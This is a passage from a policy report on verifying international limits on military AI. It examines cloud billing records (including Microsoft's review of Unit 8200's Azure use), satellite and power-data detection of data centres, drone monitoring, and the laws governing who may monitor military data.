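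Customers could also stay below a threshold by dividing their work among providers, just as some bank customers started breaking up their deposits when US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common, although competition law might restrict such exchanges.

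Heim and Egan also propose collecting regional totals every six months for computing below the threshold. A sudden rise could show that customers in one country were splitting up large projects. The totals would be unlikely to reveal a small military project, because a few hundred dollars' worth of chip time would be too small to notice.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show what a provider can learn from its own records. The case concerns stored intelligence rather than AI training, and Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, not a treaty.

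In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) published the result of a first review. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft's cloud or AI services to harm people or had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

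On 6 August the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters report in Dawn, credits their joint investigation with exposing the system. According to Lawfare, the unit had reportedly begun storing calls there in 2022 because its own infrastructure could not hold an entire population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

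Microsoft told the *Guardian* that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. The company could not have identified the kind of data from the volume alone. 11,500 terabytes could hold about 400 million hours of calls at the standard telephone rate of 64 kilobits a second, or just over 4 million hours of drone video at the 6 megabits a second estimated for OCHI's archive.

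Microsoft's standard terms prohibit storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit in the Israeli defence ministry (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

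Smith also said, in a passage reproduced by GeekWire, that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Neither the storage records, which had presumably existed since 2022, nor the first review led Microsoft to the surveillance archive. The company found supporting evidence only after reporters had told it which unit and what kind of data to look for. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* also says that the company became aware of press reports and received questions from employees, shareholders and the public. An arms control verifier may likewise find provider records useful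 for confirming a tip from an informant or an intelligence service, but much less useful for producing one. The reviewers also had emails and messages, which may have revealed more than any usage data, but a company would be reluctant to show these to a foreign inspector.

A cloud provider can switch off a service remotely, but the customer may move its data first. In Microsoft's case, seven weeks passed between the first report and Smith's announcement. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

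Sending all 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit line would take nearly 11 days, and the provider's traffic records would clearly show the transfer. But after that, any new usage records would belong to whoever received the data.

### Where the records stop

Encryption hides the content of files from a provider, and newer "confidential computing" chips protect data even while processing it. The provider can still measure storage, traffic and chip-hours, and patterns in encrypted traffic may reveal more. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that confidential computing could one day help verifiers. The hardware could certify one fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, and keep everything else secret. Someone would still have to inspect the dataset to learn what it contained.

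An air-gapped cloud can keep the same logs as a commercial one, but the logs stay on the classified network. The company that built the cloud may be unable to read them from outside, and staff who work inside are unlikely to be free to share them. Ansari considers provider records ready for use now, but says one of their main limits is that they do not cover on-premises computing.

For small weapons, the most serious gap may be that a state can move its AI training to an office workstation if it knows verifiers are reading its cloud bills. Some armed forces will still prefer a commercial cloud, as Ukraine did for DELTA.

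If verifiers gained access to a state's own data centre, they could try to classify the work there themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected this to be difficult using power readings and similar measurements if a well-resourced state tried to deceive the verifiers. They thought it might be feasible if the state temporarily let verifiers see its code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same machines. The 2026 experiments are more encouraging about detecting disguised training, but small research teams created the disguises, and a government would have its own engineers and chips.

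Each provider sees only its own part of a project. A military could store its footage with one company, have another label it, and train the model on a third company's chips. All three sets of records could be complete and accurate without any of them looking unusual.

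## What satellites, power data and intercepts can show

Foreign satellites can photograph the buildings that house a government's chips even if it refuses to share cloud records. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the buildings need cooling equipment. Electricity records and intercepted communications can provide further evidence. The research is again mostly about computing power rather than training data.

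### Counting fans from orbit

The most detailed public work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each one, which works best with images whose pixels cover 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then turns the count into an estimate of power:

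IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, on one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

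Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. When analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

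To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, analysts need to know the type of chip, which they usually infer from what the owner is known to have bought. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or roughly 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the Nebraska site 199,000 on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. It projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, or almost 2,300 per megawatt. Two sites with identical cooling could therefore differ nearly fivefold in computing capacity.

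Images can also indicate whether a building is in use. At the Huawei site, analysts looked for coloured smears over the cooling towers. Moving fan blades leave these smears because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above one building and none above another, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

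Thermal images are a more direct check. SatVu, a company that sells them, told DataCentreNews UK that close views show which substations and cooling systems are running under load. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared especially promising for finding sites that ordinary photographs miss, because chips give off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. But other buildings that use a lot of electricity, such as smelters, also give off a lot of heat.

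Satellites are better at checking a company's announcements than at finding things it hasn't announced. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its developer's press releases. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only around August.

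FAS also describes a case that resembles arms control. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The permit limit was easy to check because, like the SALT limits on missile launchers, it applied to large objects that stand outdoors.

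Both examples started with a known address. FAS considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI usually finds them through company announcements, news reports, social media posts or existing databases. After learning that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret military data centre would not be announced, but if it were on an army base, its location would suggest who owned it.

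### Where the visible signs run out

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory examine how small a data centre can become before outsiders can no longer find it. They reviewed eight proposals for verifying or enforcing limits on the most capable AI. Such a regime has to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring as factories produce them, and find existing chips that a state has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can monitor a known chip however low the limit is, but a small hidden site leaves them very little to detect.

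A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually has an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, so the cooling equipment would look unusually large for the building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

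The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks ordinary. Designs for 1 MW sites use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, and its outdoor cooling units are like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that aircraft would do much better than satellites with sites this small. Aerial photographs are sharper, but they also show only the exterior, and a state can close its airspace.

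The main test of these thresholds is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are a small sample, since a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal in a nationwide search. If such a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, analysts would have to rule out about 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million buildings.

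Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis. That analysis suggests outsiders can detect sites of that size, but it does not establish the smallest size they could detect. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

The figure also changes as newer chips deliver more computing power per megawatt. The estimate equates 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but at the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would support about 23,000, with cooling that would look the same from above.

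All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They describe the range of possibilities as very uncertain.

### Chips without an address

Another way to look for hidden sites is to subtract the chips whose owners are known from the total that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

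The 20.2 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 per cent of the total. That entry, from April 2026, corrects an error in which Epoch AI had in effect counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit is very loose because one bookkeeping error was just as large. The million could also be spread across 1,000 sites of 1,000 each, none of which would stand out in a satellite image.

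Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. A verifier who subtracts declared chips from the known total would need a figure for *S*, the number obtained secretly. Smuggled chips are one part of *S*, and the high end of the best public estimate for them is more than five times the low end.

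Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified facilities holding about 15 per cent of the chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The increase comes mainly from very large sites. The 99 sites in the catalogue have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or almost 160 MW each on average. That average is 16 times the size at which satellite detection starts to become doubtful.

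The accounts show even less about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that they assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than its customer, so an army that rented 5,000 chips from Microsoft would not appear. An army that bought 5,000 through a contractor might be counted among the "other" owners, along with small cloud companies and research laboratories.

### What the electricity meter records

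A verifier who knows how much electricity a data centre uses can estimate the most computing it could have done. A site that draws 10 MW and runs 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed performs about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could get the electricity data from devices that measure activity on the grid, or by spying on its operators. They expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations.

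Data centres have a recognisable pattern of electricity use. Their demand stays high and nearly flat, while most offices and shops use much more by day than by night. Cold stores, telephone exchanges, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

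The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. About 100 H100-equivalents can run on 0.1 MW. At that size, they also have to consider other mid-sized commercial electricity customers that run day and night, and they estimate that there are millions of these in the United States alone.

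An electricity customer known to be a data centre may not be running AI, since it could be hosting websites or processing bank payments. Kimpson and colleagues detected AI training from a rhythm in power use that repeats too quickly to show up in monthly bills or hourly readings, so a verifier would need a meter at the site that takes readings much more often. Even that meter would not show whether the training was military or civilian, because the calculations are the same.

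A small military job inside a large civilian data centre barely changes the site's total power use. The 64 graphics cards in the earlier estimate for a large vehicle detector draw perhaps 60 kilowatts with cooling. At the Huawei site that would be about 0.04 per cent of the IT power, and a change in the weather could easily alter the site's power use by more.

The records are also hard to get. Only the utility has them, so the verifier needs its cooperation or has to steal them. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them. On-site generation is not suspicious in itself, since companies like xAI already run gas turbines next to their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten see power data mainly as a complement to images. A building that looks ordinary may use a surprising amount of electricity, and a verifier with both kinds of evidence can shorten the list of suspected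 sites.

### Listening for a data centre

Nearly all the traffic of a large training run stays on cables inside the building. The public network carries only modest, irregular traffic, such as an incoming dataset, a software update or a finished model being sent out. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weak signal that a state could eliminate by disconnecting the site.

Instruments can also pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, the noise of the cooling system, and electromagnetic radiation from the computers. The instruments have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm suspicions about a particular site but can't be used to search a whole country. Vibration sensors may be most useful for underground sites, which cameras cannot photograph.

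An intercepted email in which an engineer describes a targeting model could establish a facility's military purpose when satellite images and power data leave it unclear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence, including intercepts, hacking and human sources, as one of six main layers of verification. It treats satellite images only as a supplement because a determined state can get around them. The paper adds that the effectiveness of intelligence is unclear and that other countries find its results hard to check.

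International inspectors already depend on national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. They suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones, so a third country might trust the United States to watch China and China to watch the United States.

Confidence in human sources comes partly from the size of the projects being considered, which use thousands of chips for months. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Any of them could talk, or mention the work in a message that somebody intercepts. If the project involves hiding a large data centre, builders and suppliers would know about it too. A dozen engineers adapting a public model to recognise trucks would create far fewer opportunities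 for leaks or intercepts.

### The detector and the frontier model

Outside detection works much better for very large AI models than for the software in a small drone. The table compares the illustrative vehicle detector, at 10²⁰ operations, with training runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, again assuming that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak. The times are theoretical, since engineers would not spread a small job over thousands of chips.

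| Site, in H100-equivalents | What outsiders can see if nobody hides it | Vehicle detector | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Container with ordinary air conditioning | 42 minutes | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hotel | 4 minutes | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 25 seconds | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | Very large site, hard to hide | 3 seconds | 7 hours | 29 days |

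To complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within a few months, a developer needs a site well above the 10,000 threshold. The largest sites are far above it. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. A rival could easily notice construction on that scale.

It is doubtful that satellites could verify lower compute limits on general-purpose AI. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A site with the cooling of a hotel could complete a 10²⁴-operation run in a month. States could enforce the proposal on chips they had registered, but satellites would not find unregistered ones.

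The vehicle detector needs one chip for about three days, so it is below the detection threshold by a factor of 10,000. Sharper cameras would not help, because a workstation in an office shows no outward sign that they could record. Even the 64-card version is smaller than the container in the first row.

### Watching drones, test ranges and radio links

Because outsiders can't see the training, they could look instead at how a military collects its footage. Some sensors are much easier to observe than others. Astronomers and governments track reconnaissance satellites, and anyone who knows a satellite's orbit can work out when it will pass over a given place. A radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Small cameras on roadside poles can't be found in either of these ways, and cameras like these supplied the first footage for Ukraine's Avengers software.

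Drones come somewhere in between. Radar, microphones and radio receivers can establish where they fly and for how long, at least within range. If a drone sends live video, a receiver can also measure the width of the signal and estimate the amount of data. Suppose a verifier hears 200 drones that each transmit for four hours a day. At the 2.25 gigabytes an hour given earlier, they send

200 × 4 × 2.25 = 1,800 gigabytes a day,

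or about a third of what OCHI received. The estimate shows roughly how much video the army could be storing from these links. The army may keep only part of it, or may have more on the drones' own recorders. A drone that sends its video down a fibre-optic cable has no video signal for the receiver to hear.

Following the footage beyond the ground station is harder. A verifier may spot a satellite dish or radio mast on a headquarters and infer that footage arrives there. If the footage then travels by buried cable or on a disk carried by a soldier, the verifier cannot trace it past that building.

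Test ranges don't move, so satellites can photograph them repeatedly. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Open Nuclear Network, a group that studies publicly available information, used commercial images to identify new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. A range for armed drones might have rows of old tanks, fresh craters and new launch pads. These would suggest weapons tests against vehicles, but a satellite that passes for a few minutes would probably miss the flight itself. Small drones don't need such a range and can be tested in a field.

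Even a complete film of a test could fail to show whether a weapon chose its own target. If a drone loses its radio link, keeps flying and hits a truck, it may have chosen the truck itself, or an operator may have selected the truck a minute earlier and left the drone to steer the last stretch. The drone is an autonomous weapon only in the first case, but the film would look the same in both.

Missile tests were more informative because the parties shared their data. START I required the United States and the Soviet Union, with some exceptions, to broadcast the measurements from missile test flights without encryption and to exchange recordings of them. Each side could then work out technical characteristics of the other's missiles. A comparable rule for drones would have to include the operator's commands and a reliable record of what the drone did by itself, and it would cover only declared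 tests.

The purpose of ordinary reconnaissance flights is even harder to establish. An hour of drone video of a road can help a border guard look for smugglers or an artillery officer correct the next shot, and an annotator can label the trucks in it a year later. The camera, route and radio signal are the same in all three cases, and the labelling may not have been planned when the drone took off.

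If an army's drones repeatedly circled its own parked vehicles at several heights and in different weather, a verifier might reasonably suspect that the army was collecting images for a training set. The army could answer that it was checking its camouflage or teaching new pilots, and either explanation could be true.

An outsider who tracked every flight and radio link that fed the OCHI video system in 2022 could have correctly concluded that the army was using the video to direct the fighting. The saved recordings later became valuable for training AI, but that use required no new drone flights for an outsider to track.

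## Who may lawfully monitor military data

An outsider who tracks an army's drones by radar from across the border breaks no generally accepted rule, but the legality of copying the video from the army's cloud account depends largely on who copies it. A foreign state, an international body, the cloud company and its home government have different legal powers, and none has a general right to look at military data.

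| Who monitors | What the law allows | What it forbids | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Satellite images, and radio reception from outside the territory | Entering the territory or its airspace without consent | Copying data remotely |
| An international body | Whatever the monitored state has accepted | Anything more, unless the UN Security Council orders it | How inspectors would get records from private cloud companies |
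| The provider's home government (US example) | Court orders in criminal cases, and intelligence collection against foreigners abroad | Taking customer records that a provider volunteers, with some exceptions | Using these powers to verify a treaty |
| The provider | Keeping records for billing, maintenance and security | Disclosing customers' content without consent or a legal exception | Whether it could report a customer to a treaty body |

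### Looking in from abroad

Satellites have the clearest legal position. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over outer space, so a satellite can photograph a data centre without the owner's permission. An aircraft needs permission because each state controls its own airspace. A receiver on a ship or in a neighbouring country can pick up a drone's radio link without entering the monitored state's territory, and states have long tolerated this.

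No treaty bans peacetime spying as such, although nearly every state punishes the spies it catches. Some international lawyers conclude that spying is lawful because states may do what no rule forbids. Others think that an agent who works secretly on another state's territory violates its sovereignty, whatever the agent is looking for. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyberspace law, independent experts agreed that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself but that the method can be, for instance if the intruder damages the network. Most of them thought that merely copying data from abroad broke no rule, however serious the consequences, but a minority disagreed.

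Governments also disagree about the law. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate sovereignty rule prohibiting cyber operations that fall short of coercive intervention. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful. Copying an army's drone archive would therefore be lawful in Britain's view but not in the African Union's. A government that used stolen cloud records to prove a treaty violation would be admitting to something many other governments consider illegal, and the accused state would probably try to shift attention from the violation to the theft.

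The location of the data adds another difficulty. When Ukraine put DELTA's data on servers abroad, the host countries had authority over the buildings, and the home governments of the companies running the servers may have had authority over those companies. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli say it is an open question how much influence a host country or provider gains over a war this way, and whether the data centre becomes a target. A host can also promise not to look at the data it holds. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats a data centre that holds copies of Estonian government records much like an embassy, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's consent.

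Mantellassi and Persi Paoli count at least 40 states with data-localisation rules. Some of these rules require only that a copy be kept in the country, while others require all storage, processing and access to take place there. Strict rules would narrow a verifier's search to one territory, but they would also remove a foreign host that might have been willing to cooperate.

### The promise not to interfere

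Past treaties dealt with the uncertain status of spying by protecting some of it. In Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party". The promise covered only means used in line with generally recognised principles of international law. The article also banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification, but did not require either side to change its current construction practices. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, contained a similar promise. It expired in February 2026.

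The 1972 treaty doesn't define national technical means. Satellites were the obvious example, although the US government did not officially admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978. The same wording in an AI treaty would protect a satellite that watches a data centre's cooling towers. A state could not blind the satellite with a laser, and hiding the towers under a false roof would probably count as deliberate concealment.

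The clause would be much harder to apply to an intrusion into a cloud account, because it protects only lawful means and states disagree about whether such an intrusion is lawful. Also, if removing an intruder from a network counted as interference, a state would have to leave its military systems open to its rival, which no defence ministry would accept.

Billing records do not fit the clause any better. A customer would end the flow of records by changing providers, but it would be strange to call this ordinary business decision interference with a treaty.

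Encryption raises a similar problem under the ban on concealment. Almost every cloud customer uses it, so a ministry could defend its own encryption as current practice. START I negotiators needed a separate rule against encrypting missile-test measurements. Negotiators who want readable cloud records would likewise have to specify which records and who may read them.

A treaty among many states could still include a promise not to interfere with monitoring. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the nuclear test-ban treaty both contain one, although the Uppsala dataset lists such clauses only in bilateral treaties and so seems to be incomplete. The test-ban treaty also requires states to respect each other's sovereignty when they gather information, which makes its clause an even worse fit for hacking.

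*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would support independent information gathering by the United States and China, alongside a joint technical body. Intelligence services and domestic police would work together to locate AI chips. The treaty would cover computing power rather than data, and it would give inspectors physical access to chips instead of relying on protected espionage.

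### What an international inspectorate could do

An international body has only the powers that states give it. If a treaty does not cover a defence ministry's cloud, inspectors cannot demand records from it. The main exception is an order from the UN Security Council, which imposed weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States, Russia and China, can veto such an order.

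A treaty binds the states that join it, so each state has to pass its own laws before a private company must admit inspectors. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refuses to let inspectors in. It also lets the President turn down any inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress copied that provision for AI, a President could use it to block inspections of every military data centre in the country.

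Nationality rules would also be an obstacle. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, describe how Microsoft got around this for nearly a decade by having "digital escorts" in the United States supervise engineers abroad, including in China. After their reporting, Congress barred engineers in China and other adversary countries from working on these systems. Arms control inspectors also normally work under escort. They would only observe the systems, whereas the engineers maintained them, but it is hard to imagine the same Congress admitting a Chinese inspector without many conditions.

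### What Washington can demand from a cloud company

American law has an unusually wide reach because the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented cloud infrastructure in 2024 (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what these companies may disclose. A provider that serves the public may not give anyone the content of a customer's files without the customer's consent or another listed exception. It also may not volunteer customer records, such as login times, to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. The Act would not by itself stop a provider from giving a foreign government or a treaty organisation a count of a ministry's chip-hours, although the ministry's contract probably would. A state that wanted to prove its compliance could consent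 to the disclosure, which would lift the restrictions in both the Act and the contract.

Without consent, the government has to compel the provider to disclose data. It normally needs a warrant for content. It needs a court order for detailed usage records, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A foreign ministry that trains a forbidden targeting model may have broken a treaty without committing a crime under American law.

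The CLOUD Act of 2018 extended these powers by requiring providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data under their control whether it is "within or outside of the United States". The Act also lets foreign authorities send their own orders directly to American companies if their government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. But these orders must concern serious crime, so the Act is of little use to a verifier. Its reach has still made other governments wary. Allison and Triolo describe a political backlash in France, where people saw the Act as another attempt to apply American law abroad.

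Foreign-intelligence law fits the purpose better. The 2024 version of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Each year, a special court approved categories of collection rather than individual targets. That version was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress was working on a renewal that month, according to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A foreign defence ministry that stored drone video with an American company would be a plausible target, since information about another country's military is a standard kind of foreign intelligence.

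The results would be secret, however, and the US government would decide whether to share them. Section 702 also forbids targeting Americans, so it cannot be used to monitor the Pentagon or its American contractors. China has comparable power over its own cloud companies, because its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Each government can therefore watch foreigners who use its country's clouds, but neither has any reason to use these laws to reveal what its own military is doing.

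### Europe's exemptions for the military

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, which can include drone video of faces or number plates but rarely includes a count of chip-hours. The regulation does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law applies even when a government orders communications companies to keep or hand over customer data for national security reasons. National law governs when a state's own agencies intercept the data without involving a company. A member state would therefore face more restrictions under EU law if it verified a treaty through providers' records than if it used its intelligence service.

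EU law also limits access to cloud data by governments outside the EU. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although the regulation allows transfers on some other grounds. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with EU or member-state law. A verification treaty could provide the legal basis for access, but only if it explicitly covered cloud records.

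The EU's AI Act would help even less. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The Act's documentation and record-keeping requirements can therefore apply to the civilian version of a vehicle detector, but not to a version that a company builds only for an armed drone. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, so the EU would know about a large commercial model but not about an army's later adaptation of it.

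### Know-your-customer rules

Since 2021, American officials have been trying to require cloud providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must. Allison and Triolo trace the effort to an order that Donald Trump signed in the last days of his first term, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into US government networks. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a second aim, finding out when foreigners used American clouds to train large models.

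In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their large AI training runs. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment source and internet addresses, and the places from which the customer would use the service, and kept these records for at least two years after the account closed. Reports on training runs would have included the computing power involved and the expected start and end dates, as Allison and Triolo explain.

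This information would be useful to a verifier, but the rule was not written for verification. Providers could share the identity records with third parties only where the rule or other law allowed it. The reporting duty was aimed mainly at models with at least tens of billions of weights. The largest public detection model that developers adapt for drones is too small by a factor of roughly 180.

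Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on training runs. His own 2021 order, which supported the identity checks, stayed in place. AGORA still listed the identity-check rule as a proposal in March 2025. Members of Congress were drafting legislation in 2026 to require the same checks, which suggests the rule was never finalized.

A draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 11 January, would require providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would also have to tell the intelligence agencies if a customer was linked to a "specified foreign entity", a category in US tax law that includes the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act on 26 June, but accounts differ on what it requires. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's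 *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes voluntary reporting of suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but also quotes Moolenaar saying the bill would require identity checks. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes the checks as mandatory.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. It passed the House in January 2026 but still needed Senate approval and the President's signature, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mandatory identity checks for cloud customers were still only a proposal in late June. The wider rules on AI chips have kept changing. In November the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to close what *Commerce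 Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as a gap in the controls.

Even if Congress passed the strictest of these measures, American providers would only have to check foreign customers. The 2024 proposal exempted any account whose holder and main owners were all US persons, a term that covers American companies as well as citizens, so the Pentagon and an American drone maker would both have been exempt. China could not rely on such a scheme to monitor the United States, so it would be a poor basis for a treaty between them. It might still give Washington some information about the Chinese army's contractors.

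Allison and Triolo suggest a version that other countries might find easier to accept. It resembles the UN Scientific Advisory Board's plan for cloud companies to confirm that developers have reported their large training runs, but governments would also exchange selected information from the reports under agreed criteria. Their version would still depend on each government reporting honestly about its own military.

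### When training data counts as an export

Export controls are among the few existing laws that can apply to training data itself. A 2026 analysis by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains how. Most large arms exporters base their control lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-state agreement with separate entries for military software and military technology. Technology here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so it could include labelled images or a trained model.

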